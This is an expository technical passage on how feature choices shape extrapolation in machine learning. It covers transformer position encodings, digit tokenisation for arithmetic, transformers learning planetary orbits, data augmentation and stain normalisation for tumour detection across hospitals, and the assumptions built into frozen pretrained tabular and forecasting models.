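The meaning of a sentence depends on the order of its words, so a transformer needs information about each word's position. It receives text as tokens, and a number like 1,234 can be a single token or be split into chunks or individual digits. The methods for encoding positions and splitting numbers are both feature maps, and they affect whether a model trained on short sequences and small numbers also works on longer sequences and larger numbers.

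### Four ways to encode position

In the *attention* step of a transformer, the network computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v for each token. The score qᵢ·kⱼ determines how much weight token j has in the output for token i, which is a weighted average of the values. Positions don't enter this calculation, so shuffling the other tokens leaves the output unchanged. Most language models restrict attention to earlier tokens, which gives the model some information about order, but designers usually add an explicit encoding of position as well.

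A *learned* encoding stores one trainable vector for each position, and the network adds that vector to the token's vector. GPT-2 and BERT use learned encodings, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). If the training texts have at most 1,024 tokens, position 1,025 has no trained vector, just as a chemical element absent from the training data has no trained weight under one-hot coding.

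*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, used a *sinusoidal* encoding instead. Position t has the coordinates

sin(t/10000^(2i/d)) and cos(t/10000^(2i/d)), for i = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1,

where d is the length of the token vectors. Each pair places the position on a circle, with wavelengths from about 6 tokens to nearly 63,000. Moving k tokens along turns each pair by a fixed angle, so the encoding of t + k is a linear function of the encoding of t, as *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) proves. Learned encodings gave nearly identical results in the original experiments, but the transformer's inventors chose sinusoids because they might extrapolate to longer sequences.

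The slow waves in a position encoding hinder extrapolation to longer texts. Over a training text of 512 tokens, a wave 60,000 tokens long advances by only 3°. At position 5,000 it has advanced by 30°, far outside the range of angles covered in training.

*Rotary* encoding, which the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models use, rotates the queries and keys instead of adding a vector. For one pair of coordinates, let R(α) be a rotation by the angle α. The score between a query at position m and a key at position n is then

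(R(mθ)q)·(R(nθ)k) = q·R((n − m)θ)k,

so it depends on the distance between the tokens and not on where they stand in the text. *Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* (2021) shows how this extends to longer vectors, where each pair of coordinates has its own θ. The encoding assumes that a phrase works the same way anywhere in a text, which is usually sensible. But a longer text also contains longer distances, and for the slow rotations these produce new angles.

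A *linear bias* lowers the score between two tokens in proportion to their distance, without a rotation or extra vector. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) describes a method called ALiBi, which subtracts s·|i − j| from the score between tokens i and j, where s is a fixed slope that differs between parts of the network. With a slope of 0.5, the score for a token ten places back falls by 5, which multiplies its weight by e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. Models trained this way on short sequences matched or beat sinusoidal models trained on longer ones. The method builds in the assumption that distant tokens matter less, which is a poor assumption if the answer to a question is on the first page of a long document.

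Later work supports the explanation based on unfamiliar angles. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) compared encodings within one architecture. The rotary version failed at 16,000 tokens, and a version with no encoding degraded sharply by 32,000. A version that kept only the fast rotations still retrieved information well at much greater lengths. *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (Huo and Li, 2026) uses rotations that complete whole turns within a fixed number of tokens, so a short text already contains every angle. Two tokens exactly that far apart would have the same angle, so Huo and Li combine this encoding with attention limited to a window of that length. After training on 768 tokens, their models found a passkey hidden in 16,000 tokens with 99–100% accuracy, compared with 11–37% for standard ways of stretching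 rotary encoding.

### A task in which only position matters

Aguilar and colleagues tested position encodings on a task whose labels repeat exactly every P positions. They filled a table with P labels, each chosen at random from 256 options, and the correct label at position t was entry t mod P. Guessing gives an error of 99.61%. The tokens were random and carried no information about the labels. The training sequences covered four periods, and the test covered the next two.

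They ran the task on a transformer and on two *state-space models*, Mamba and S4D, which read a sequence step by step and update a memory of fixed size. Reading in order already gives these two some information about position, but Aguilar and colleagues added the same encodings to all three. The exact encoding was (sin 2πt/P, cos 2πt/P), the circle map with the right period. The errors beyond the training range for P = 64 were:

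| Encoding | Transformer | Mamba | S4D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact period | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sinusoidal | 98.4% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| Learned | 97.7% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| Rotary | 90.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Fourier, learnable frequencies | 66.7% | 66.8% | 59.6% |
| None | 98.4% | 97.9% | 82.7% |

With periods up to 512, the exact encoding had an error of at most 0.2%. The sinusoidal, learned and rotary encodings all fitted the training positions perfectly, so their failure to extrapolate did not show in the training error.

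The learnable Fourier encoding could have expressed the right answer, since training could adjust its frequencies to match P. The transformer's average of 66.7% comes from three runs with a standard deviation of 47.1, which would result if one run extrapolated perfectly and two failed completely. All three fitted the training data, so being able to express the right continuation was not enough to ensure extrapolation, as with the adjustable frequencies in the same group's periodic benchmark.

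Aguilar and colleagues attribute the good result to the feature map rather than the architecture, but one of their own results is an exception. With a period of 512 and a memory of size 16, S4D had no error inside or beyond the training range, even without any encoding. The error beyond the range was 81.5% with a memory of 64 and 98.9% with a memory of 256. S4D's memory consists of components that can oscillate, so the model can probably represent the period without an encoding when it has few other ways to fit the data. This result is consistent with treating features and model class as a single choice, but not with attributing good extrapolation to the features alone.

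Performance on this task is also weak evidence of which encoding suits ordinary text, because position was the only useful information and one of the encodings was given the exact period. Rotary encoding describes distances between tokens, which don't help when the tokens are random. When the training data contained 32 periods instead of four, its error fell to 45.6%, while the sinusoidal encoding's was still 90.1%.

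### Adding longer numbers

Addition is a more natural test, because the rule is the same for numbers of any length. A model shows *length generalisation* if it trains on short sums and can solve longer ones. Transformers do this badly with the usual notation, but two changes to the notation help a great deal.

One way to help a language model add numbers is to have it write the answer backwards. A language model produces its output from left to right, but the first digit of a sum can depend on the last digits of the inputs. For example, 4,998 + 1 = 4,999, but 4,999 + 1 = 5,000. If the model writes the units digit first, each new digit depends only on two input digits and a carry.

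The other change is to number digits by place value. In 653 + 49, 3 and 9 belong in the same column, but the distance between them in the text depends on how long the numbers are. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, gave all units digits one position, all tens digits the next, and so on. They called these positions Abacus embeddings. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) notes that Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) had the same idea independently in *Position Coupling*.

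Each position still has a learned vector, so a model trained on 20-digit numbers would have no learned vector for a 50th digit. Both groups therefore started the numbering at a random point during training. McLeish and colleagues used starting points from 1 to 100, so the digits of a 20-digit number could fall anywhere from position 1 to position 119. A 100-digit test number then uses only positions covered in training, so much of the extrapolation becomes interpolation.

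A standard transformer trained with this encoding on sums of up to 20 digits solved 92.9% of longer sums, with up to 100 digits. Accuracy rose to 99.1% when McLeish and colleagues also fed the input to every layer and applied the same layer repeatedly, as a person repeats the same step for each column. Cho and colleagues' models could solve longer sums when they were trained on longer ones. Training on up to 10 digits was enough for 70-digit sums, and training on up to 20 digits was enough for 135-digit sums.

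The best notation also depended on the network. Cho and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer did almost perfectly when they reversed the digits and padded shorter numbers with zeros, but a six-layer transformer did slightly worse with both changes than without them. They suspect that the larger network was flexible enough to learn shortcuts that work only at the training lengths.

Several newer systems also change how the model performs addition. *Rational Transductors* (2026) adds a component that can represent a *finite-state machine*, a device with a fixed number of internal states. That is enough for addition, which only requires remembering the carry between columns. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), Malach, Saremi and colleagues gave models pointers that they could move along the text to read one digit at a time, and trained them on the worked steps of long addition. They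 proved that a model with a fixed-size memory cannot solve such tasks at every length without repeated access to an outside memory. With the pointers, Mamba and an older recurrent network succeeded, while transformers trained on the same steps failed.

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) reports the longest extrapolation so far. It trains small networks that read one cell of a grid, write a symbol, and move one cell left, right, up or down. The networks learn from recordings of each action an expert program takes, but not its internal state. A digit's position is never an input, so a longer number gives the network the same local situations in a longer sequence.

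| Study | Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers solved | Help supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| McLeish and colleagues | 20 digits | 120 digits | place-value positions |
| Cho and colleagues | 30 digits | 200 digits | place-value positions, zero-padding |
| *Rational Transductors* | 40 digits | 1,000 digits | finite-state component |
| Malach and colleagues | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | worked steps, pointers |
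| Papazov and colleagues | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | worked steps, external grid |

These lengths can't be compared fairly, because a model trained on worked steps gets far more information than one trained on sums and answers. Papazov and colleagues say that transformers usually extrapolate to two to seven times the training length, even with special notation. Their own figure of 5,000 digits is only the longest length they tested. After training on 250 recordings, their model added two 5,000-digit numbers consisting only of nines, which took about 50 million consecutive correct actions.

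Even so, the recordings don't determine the rule. Papazov and colleagues constructed a controller for binary addition that reproduces every possible recording of up to three digits but stops too early on longer numbers. It needs only 14 internal states, compared with 11 for the correct program. Some of the trained networks were large enough to represent this controller, yet training led to a solution that passed the longest tests in five of six configurations of these larger networks. The data and the model class allowed both rules, so the choice between them must have come from the training procedure, including its starting weights. Features, labels and model class don't account for this procedural bias. It is still unknown why the procedure favoured the correct rule, and other training schedules failed.

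Tests on numbers up to some finite length cannot show that a network adds correctly at every length. Papazov and colleagues therefore extracted small discrete programs from some trained networks and proved that these programs add numbers of any length. The guarantee applies to the networks themselves only under further assumptions, which the team has checked by experiment but not proved.

### Cutting numbers into tokens

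In the addition experiments, every digit has its own token, but commercial language models often don't represent numbers this way. Their tokenisers compress text by merging common strings, so they can split similar numbers differently. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats tokenisation schemes as assumptions about representation that affect performance, along with model size and data.

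According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), early Llama models and the Qwen models give each digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. With three-digit tokens, longer numbers have to be split. Splitting from the left turns 12345 into 123 and 45, and 1234 into 123 and 4, so the token 123 counts hundreds in the first number and tens in the second. Splitting from the right gives 12 and 345, and 1 and 234, so the last token always counts units and the one before it always counts thousands. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) reports that grouping from the right has improved integer arithmetic by up to 20%.

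Token size changes what the model has to learn. There are 100 pairs of single digits but a million pairs of three-digit groups, so the training data cover a much smaller share of the three-digit pairs. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) adds that a model with multi-digit tokens must produce a short answer such as 578 in one step, while a single-digit model can produce the 5 first and the other digits in later steps.

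Another option is to encode a number's size instead of its digits. xVal multiplies one fixed vector by the number's value, so 500 and 501 have almost the same representation. This works well for interpolation but loses the exact digits that arithmetic needs. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested a different one-token encoding against single digits. The best encoding seems to depend on the calculation. On a scale where higher is better, the one-token encoding scored 0.93 against 0.63 for multiplication and 0.93 against 0.44 for division, but only 0.49 against 0.82 for calculating a mean.

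### Planetary orbits as tokens

OLS could recover Kepler's law from the exoplanet data because someone had already taken logarithms of the right variables. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer would learn the underlying physics without such help. They simulated ten million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next positions. They turned positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate's range, from −50 to 50 AU, into 7,000 bins.

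The transformer predicted orbits in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. Vafa and colleagues then tested what it had learned by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it a little further on a new task. If it used the masses, relative positions and velocities that determine motion in Newton's theory, it should need only a few examples to learn other simple functions of these quantities. But when fine-tuned on 1% of the true gravitational forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest badly.

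Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the gravitational force in 10,000 solar systems, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search method did not cause the failure. They conclude that the transformer relied on separate rules of thumb for different data.

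Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to the bins. Each bin starts training with its own random vector, so the vectors of neighbouring bins are no more alike than those of distant ones, and the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. To test how well Vafa's trained model had learned this, they looked for a direction in its vectors along which the bins lay in their true order and spacing. The best direction had an R² of only 0.86 for each coordinate. Calculating gravity requires distances, which the network had to work out from these imprecise positions.

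In small experiments on sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that the error of this map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52·D^(−1.15)·V^(1.33),

where D is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Fewer bins help, but they also make the predictions coarser.

A model can instead take the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby positions are similar from the start. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues explain that small errors build up when a model predicts an orbit step by step from its own outputs. In their tests, the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew away. Bins limit this buildup by rounding every prediction to one of a fixed set of values. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the past positions during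 training, so that the network learned to correct for slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates worked better than bins at every dataset size they tried. Without noise, continuous coordinates worked worse than bins on large datasets, which is consistent with what Vafa and colleagues found.

Better coordinates did not lead the network to Newton's law, however. That depended on the *context length*, the number of past positions available for each prediction. Over a short time step Δt, Newtonian motion satisfies approximately

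next position = 2·(current position) − (previous position) + acceleration·Δt²,

so two positions and the acceleration are enough. Liu and colleagues trained networks with context lengths of 2 and 100 and tested how well a weighted sum of the internal activity could reproduce various physical quantities:

| Context length | R² for gravitational force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
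| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with the long context seems to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it, much as Kepler described orbits. The network that receives only two positions represents the force almost perfectly. The two kinds of network differ only in how much of the past they receive, so context length acts as a choice of features here.

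The long-context network also predicted orbits more accurately, because a curve fitted to many points is less affected by an error in any one of them. Someone who chose between the networks by prediction error would choose the one that fits ellipses. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the force-based network would do better in situations unlike the training data, but they didn't test this.

The conjecture is plausible for some changes. If a passing star deflected a planet, the old ellipse would no longer describe the planet's orbit, but a rule based on the last two positions could still work once the star had gone. The conjecture is less convincing for distant orbits, because no planet in the training data was more than 3.6 units from the sun. A network that represents the force accurately within that range won't necessarily continue it as 1/r² at 10 units, where the shape of its activation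 functions may determine its output instead.

Choosing the short context also takes more knowledge of physics than it appears to. Two positions are enough only because every sun in Liu and colleagues' simulations had the same mass. In Vafa's simulations the masses varied, and two positions don't determine how strongly a sun of unknown mass pulls. A third position would make it possible to calculate the acceleration, but whoever chooses the context length has to know that beforehand.

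## Data augmentation and normalisation as claims about what does not matter

When Liu and colleagues added noise to past planetary positions, they used a form of *data augmentation*, which means training on altered copies of the examples with the labels unchanged. A modeller who mirrors a photograph of a cat and keeps the label "cat" assumes that the label doesn't depend on which way the cat faces. *Normalisation* relies on the same kind of assumption, but it converts every input to a standard form, in training and in use, so that the variation never reaches the model.

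### Averaging over a group

Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, describe augmentation as an average over a *group* of transformations. In a group, any two transformations in succession amount to a third one in the group, and each has another that undoes it. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees are an example. For a group of m transformations g, augmented training minimises

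(1/n) Σᵢ (1/m) Σ_g ℓ(f(gxᵢ), yᵢ)

instead of the ordinary training error. In practice the algorithm picks one transformation at random each time it uses an example, which gives the same training step on average.

With squared error, the inner average for one example splits into two parts:

(1/m) Σ_g (f(gx) − y)² = (f̄(x) − y)² + (1/m) Σ_g (f(gx) − f̄(x))²,

where f̄(x) is the average of f(gx) over the group. The first part is the error of the average prediction, and the second is the spread of the predictions across the copies. If the label is 1 and the network predicts 0.9 for one copy and 0.5 for the other, the two parts are 0.09 and 0.04. Lowering the augmented loss therefore tends to make the predictions agree.

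The average f̄, taken over the transformed copies of x, is exactly invariant because transforming x first only changes the order of the terms. f itself is only approximately invariant, unlike a network with the symmetry built in, because training seldom reduces the spread of its outputs across those copies to zero and controls that spread only for the training examples.

Chen and colleagues prove that augmentation lowers variance. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) explains that the random error in an estimated loss comes partly from differences between examples and partly from differences between copies of the same example, and that averaging over the copies removes the second part. The proof assumes that altered inputs are as common in the data as the originals. When this is only roughly true, averaging also introduces bias, and augmentation can do harm.

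The bias can be large. A handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9. Suppose half the training images show a 6 and half a 9, and we rotate each one by 180 degrees with probability 1/2 while keeping its label. Half the images that now look like a 6 are labelled 9, so a network can do no better than guess. Rotations of up to 15 degrees don't cause this problem, but they don't form a group, because twelve 15-degree rotations add up to the 180 degrees that turn a 6 into a 9.

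Augmentation can help a model extrapolate by extending the training window W to include transformed versions of training inputs that the original data lacked but the test data contains. The feature map, label map and model class stay the same, so augmentation is another influence on extrapolation that the triple (φ, ψ, M) leaves out. Aguilar and colleagues, however, count it as an implicit way to supply a structural commitment.

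Normalisation does change the feature map. Like the circle map, it gives an input and its altered copies the same coordinates, so the model makes exactly the same prediction for all of them. But to normalise an image, you have to work out from the image itself which transformation to undo, whereas augmentation only needs a way to produce plausible alterations.

### Tissue from different hospitals

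Tumour detection is a useful test of both methods because images from different hospitals differ in ways unrelated to cancer. Thin slices of tissue are almost transparent, so laboratories stain them with two dyes. Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns most of the rest pink. The exact colours depend on the reagents, the procedure and the scanner.

Camelyon17 is a collection of lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals. The usual benchmark version divides 50 slides into about 456,000 small images, and the task is to decide whether the centre of each image contains tumour tissue. Three hospitals supply the training data. According to *A Tool Bottleneck Framework for Clinically-Informed and Interpretable Medical Image Understanding* (2025), the test hospital was chosen for its distinct staining, so the benchmark favours methods that deal with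 colour. A standard network in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) correctly classified 96.6% of new images from the training hospitals, but only 78.7% and 67.3% of those from the other two.

Colour can also mislead a network during training. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, note that stain colour happens to correlate with the presence of a tumour in data from the hospitals that supplied the training set.

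### The Beer–Lambert law and Macenko normalisation

Under the Beer–Lambert law, each layer of dye absorbs the same fraction of the light that reaches it. If one layer lets through a quarter of the light, two layers let through a sixteenth. A logarithm turns this multiplication into addition. Let I₀ be the brightness of clear glass and I the brightness of a pixel in one colour channel. The *optical density*, −log(I/I₀), is then proportional to the amount of dye. For three colour channels and two dyes,

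optical density = S·c,

where c lists the amounts of the two dyes at that pixel, and S has one column for each dye, giving how strongly it absorbs red, green and blue. The same tissue can have a different S at each hospital.

In 2009 Marc Macenko and colleagues proposed a way to estimate S from a single image and replace it with a standard one:

1. Convert every pixel to optical density and discard those that are nearly clear.
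2. Find the plane in which the remaining points mostly lie, since all mixtures of two dyes lie in one plane.
3. Measure the angle of each point within the plane. Leaving out the outermost 1% at either end, the extreme angles belong to nearly pure haematoxylin and nearly pure eosin, and they give the two columns of S.
4. Calculate the amounts c at every pixel by least squares.
5. Rescale these amounts to the range of a reference image, and compute new colours from them with the reference image's S.

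The new image shows the tissue roughly as it would look if the reference laboratory had stained it.

### Five treatments of the same images

The tumour detector whose five runs disagreed at a new hospital was the untreated case in a wider comparison by Aguilar and colleagues. They trained the same network, ResNet-18, on 60,000 images, with five seeds for each treatment. They used a single training image as the reference for Macenko normalisation, and they used no images from the test hospital in training or in deciding when to stop.

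| Treatment | Accuracy, training hospitals | AUC, training hospitals | Accuracy, test hospital | AUC, test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 0.998 | 68.2% | 0.754 |
| Macenko normalisation | 97.6% | 0.996 | 94.1% | 0.984 |
| Per-image standardisation | 97.8% | 0.997 | 94.1% | 0.987 |
| Random colour changes in training | 96.8% | 0.995 | 91.4% | 0.969 |
| One fixed colour change | 98.4% | 0.998 | 57.7% | 0.631 |

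Before normalisation, the average colour of images from the test hospital was 3.0 standard deviations from that of the training images, and only 29% of the test images fell inside the region that contains 95% of the training images. Macenko normalisation reduced the distance to 0.4 standard deviations and raised the share to 95%. The standard deviation of the AUC across seeds fell from 0.059 to 0.001, so most of the disagreement between seeds seems to have come from the difference in colour.

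The fixed colour change is a control in which Aguilar and colleagues applied the same randomly chosen recolouring to every image from every hospital, leaving the hospitals as different from each other as before. The low score shows that altering the colours is not enough by itself. It is less clear why the control did worse than no treatment, and the size of the drop may depend on which recolouring they drew.

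The two treatments with the highest accuracy at the training hospitals were the two worst at the test hospital. Anyone who chose by ordinary validation would have left the images untreated. Colour probably improves prediction slightly at the training hospitals, and the other three treatments lose that benefit.

### More than one map works

Per-image standardisation involves no theory of dyes. In each colour channel it subtracts the image's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ. If a different scanner changes every value x in a channel to ax + b, with a positive, then

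(ax + b − (aμ + b))/(aσ) = (x − μ)/σ,

so the change disappears. *Two-step artificial intelligence system for endoscopic gastric biopsy improves the diagnostic accuracy* describes nearly the same method for stomach biopsies, with a final step that rescales each channel to the average mean and standard deviation of the training data.

On Camelyon17 this simple method did at least as well as Macenko normalisation, so the physical model was not needed. That counts against a strong reading of Aguilar and colleagues' claim that the representation must match the data-generating process. So does the fact that random colour changes raised the AUC to 0.969 without changing the feature map. For this experiment, Aguilar and colleagues conclude only that adequate adaptation to each image separates success from failure. The results support this weaker claim, but it has little content unless "adequate"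 can be defined without looking at the test scores.

A good normalisation map can reasonably be defined as one that removes the differences between hospitals and keeps those between tumour and healthy tissue. Many maps can do this, because a classifier only has to separate two classes. Far fewer would work for Kepler's law, where the predicted period has to keep growing with the right exponent. Unlabelled images from a new hospital are enough to check that the hospital differences are gone, as in the comparison of average colours. Checking that the tissue differences remain requires labels, since a map that turned every image a uniform grey would make the hospitals match perfectly but also erase the tumours.

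Macenko normalisation has been less successful elsewhere. In *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees*, Hong (2026) measured an accuracy of 78.0% with it at the same test hospital, with a standard deviation of 14.7 points between runs, compared with 63.9% without treatment. Hong used a different network, more training images and a slide-level measure, and notes that the method depends on the choice of reference image. In *MorphGen* (2025), which trained on one hospital at a time, Macenko normalisation raised the average accuracy from 62.4% to 73.3%, but lowered it from 65.9% to 62.4% for one of the five training hospitals. *SemaNorm* (2026) found that conventional normalisation shifts the internal representations even of large pathology models that are robust to staining, which suggests that normalisation may alter more than colour.

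### Targeted augmentation

Gao and colleagues call each hospital, camera or microphone a *domain*. They classify features by whether the features vary between domains and whether they help predict the label in new domains. In Camelyon17, stain colour varies between hospitals and doesn't help predict the label. Tissue features linked to cancer stage do help, but they also vary, because one training hospital had many more late-stage patients than the other two. *Targeted augmentation* randomises stain colour and leaves the stage-related features unchanged. Generic augmentation, such as flipping, changes neither, while domain-invariant augmentation tries to randomise both.

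They analysed these approaches in a linear model with unlimited data from each of D training domains. Let p be the number of features that vary between domains, and B the extra error of a model that ignores them all. When D is below p, the expected extra error in new domains is at least B(1 − D/p) with generic augmentation or none. With domain-invariant augmentation, the expected extra error is exactly B regardless of D. With targeted augmentation, it shrinks at least as fast as (log D)/D once D is large enough. For 5 useful features, 500 useless ones, 200 domains and the variance ratio from their simulations, the expected extra error is at least 0.60B with generic augmentation and at most 0.07B with targeted augmentation.

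The number of images per domain doesn't appear in these formulas. A million more images from the same three hospitals would still show only those hospitals' staining.

On Camelyon17, Gao and colleagues obtained these results:

| Method | Alteration | Accuracy, test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 65.2% |
| CutMix | pastes part of one image into another | 60.9% |
| MixUp | blends two images | 69.4% |
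| LISA | blends or pastes images of the same class from different hospitals | 73.6% |
| RandAugment | applies random general-purpose changes | 75.3% |
| Stain colour jitter | varies colour along the two dyes | 90.5% |

Stain colour jitter, the targeted method, also raised accuracy at the training hospitals, from 89.3% to 96.7%. Extrapolation can therefore improve without the loss of accuracy on the training distribution seen in Aguilar and colleagues' experiment. With CLIP, a large pretrained model, the method raised accuracy at the test hospital much less, from 96.0% to 97.1%.

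Another of their experiments suggests that the theory overstates the harm of randomising useful features. They trained a model to identify species in photographs from wildlife cameras, and augmented the data by pasting the animals onto other backgrounds. The F1 score was 30.2 without augmentation. It rose to 36.5 when the backgrounds came only from cameras that had recorded the same species, which roughly preserves the habitat, and to 34.7 when they came from any camera. Habitat is a useful clue to the species, but randomising it lost less than a third of the gain.

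The modeller still has to decide how strong the colour changes should be. In Hong's experiments, accuracy at the test hospital was 80.4% with weak stain jitter and 88.4% with strong jitter. Hong's own method estimates from 1,000 training images how much the stains vary, then trains the network on the most damaging change within that range. Its accuracy was 93.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

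Hong also states that each stain parameter of a new hospital will fall within the estimated range with at least 95% confidence. The inequality behind this figure assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the 1,000 training images, which all came from three hospitals. It therefore applies to new images from those three hospitals, but not to images from a fourth.

Two other approaches need less knowledge of staining but more data. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a Fourier transform to separate each image into amplitudes, which carry much of its colour and texture, and phases, which carry much of its structure. It then blends amplitudes and pixels between images from different hospitals. This improved accuracy on Camelyon17 by 4.9 points over generic methods, but it requires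 unlabelled images from the new hospital. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses matched images of the same tissue that differ in staining or scanner. From these pairs, a model can learn which differences are irrelevant, at least for the equipment and stains they cover.

### When broad augmentation fails or harms

Generic augmentation often leaves the important difference unchanged. Flipping an image doesn't change its stain, so a flipped dataset contains no new colours. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, generic augmentation still helped when data were scarce, because it discouraged models from memorising individual examples. But it helped much less than targeted augmentation unless there were very many domains.

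Some alterations also damage the evidence for the label. Gao and colleagues suggest that CutMix lowered accuracy because it mixes cells from different images. Its labels are probably also a problem, because CutMix combines the labels of two images in proportion to their areas, whereas the label in Camelyon17 depends only on the central ninth of the image. Pasting tumour tissue into the corner of a healthy image makes the label partly "tumour" even though the centre is still healthy.

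Average accuracy can hide this kind of damage. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports that strong augmentation lowered accuracy on some ImageNet classes by up to 20% compared with milder augmentation. A heavily altered picture of a car can look like a typical picture of a wheel, so the two classes overlap, much as 6 and 9 do under rotation. Adjusting the augmentation for particular classes improved accuracy on the affected classes by 2.5%.

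If the alterations are poorly chosen, searching for the most damaging ones can make the problem worse. Hong tested AdvST, which searches this way over hue, contrast and sharpness, and got 56.4% accuracy, compared with 63.9% without augmentation. Blurring makes cell nuclei harder to distinguish, so some of these alterations may have removed the evidence of a tumour.

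## What pretrained models assume, and how the input format changes it

A modeller who augments data or normalises images chooses an assumption and can state it. A pretrained model already has assumptions, which its developers chose or which it picked up by chance from its training data. How a frozen model extrapolates depends on what it learned in pretraining and on how the user formats the new data.

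### A prior made of synthetic tables

TabPFN is a transformer that fills in missing values in one column of a table. The user supplies rows with known labels (the context) and rows without labels (the queries), and the network predicts the missing labels in one pass, without training on that table. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues trained it on about 100 million synthetic tables (*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, 2025). For each table, a program draws a random graph of causes and effects, sends random numbers through it, and picks some points in the graph as features and one as the label. The links between points include decision trees and small neural networks with functions such as sine, modulo and ReLU, and each link adds noise. The program then hides some labels, and training adjusts the transformer to predict them.

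The program acts as a *prior* in the Bayesian sense, a statement of which processes are likely before any data arrive. Let s be a possible process and D the context. Merlin and Silva (2026), in *TS2TabPFN*, write the prediction that the network approximates as

p(y | x, D) ∝ ∫ p(y | x, s) · p(D | s) · p(s) ds.

Each process contributes its own prediction, weighted by how well it fits the data, p(D | s), and by how often the program generates it, p(s). If two processes fit equally well on the training window W, only p(s) determines their relative weights. Suppose the program generated the sine 99 times for every time it generated the Taylor polynomial T₉. If both fit the data from [−π, π] equally well, the odds would stay at 99 to 1. The median prediction at 3π would be close to 0, but the mean would be about 8, because T₉ is 796 there. An unusual strength of this approach is that its developers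 wrote the prior explicitly, as a program they can change.

### Why random splits teach interpolation

The network only approximates the Bayesian answer, and it learns to do so for the kinds of query used in training. Hoo, Müller and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Tables to Time* that TabPFN's second version was trained on synthetic tables, each split at random into context and query rows. With n context rows, a query's label is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 labels. It therefore falls outside the range of the context labels with probability 2/(n + 1), or about 2% for 100 rows, and usually only slightly. By contrast, when the context is the first 100 values of a steadily rising series, every later value falls outside their range.

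Some of the synthetic processes are linear, so an exact Bayesian prediction under this prior could continue a trend, but the training queries did little to teach the network to do this. The choice of queries is thus a second assumption, which the list of synthetic processes doesn't show.

### Frozen models on the sine and the power law

Aguilar and colleagues gave their sine and power-law tasks to TabPFN and to TimesFM, a forecasting model that Google researchers published in 2024. TimesFM learned mainly from records of Google searches and Wikipedia page views, plus synthetic series that include sine waves. The weights of both models stayed fixed. The errors beyond W were:

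| True function | Input format | TabPFN | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin x | x | 226.2% | 8.9% |
| sin x | sin x, cos x | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| x² | x, predicting y | 80.3% | 77.7% |
| x² | log x, predicting log y | 85.4% | 28.3% |
| exponential | x, predicting y | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| exponential | x, predicting log y | 100.0% | 29.6% |

The sine and cosine columns again turn extrapolation into interpolation, which TabPFN does well. TimesFM's improvement is harder to interpret because, in Google's code, the function that accepts such extra columns combines the network with a linear regression on them. The regression probably accounts for some of the improvement, since OLS alone makes no error with these features.

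The correct logarithms don't help TabPFN, because they leave the test inputs outside the training range. Aguilar and colleagues explain that TabPFN keeps its output within the range of the training labels. This is roughly right, but the errors show that the limit isn't strict. The true values of x² average about 41 on the test range, so an error of 85.4% requires an average forecast of at least 6, while the true values on W never exceed 4. TimesFM did better with the logarithms, though still far worse than OLS, whose error on x² was 3.2%. TimesFM also had to forecast about 1,016 points from a context of 128, an unusually long horizon.

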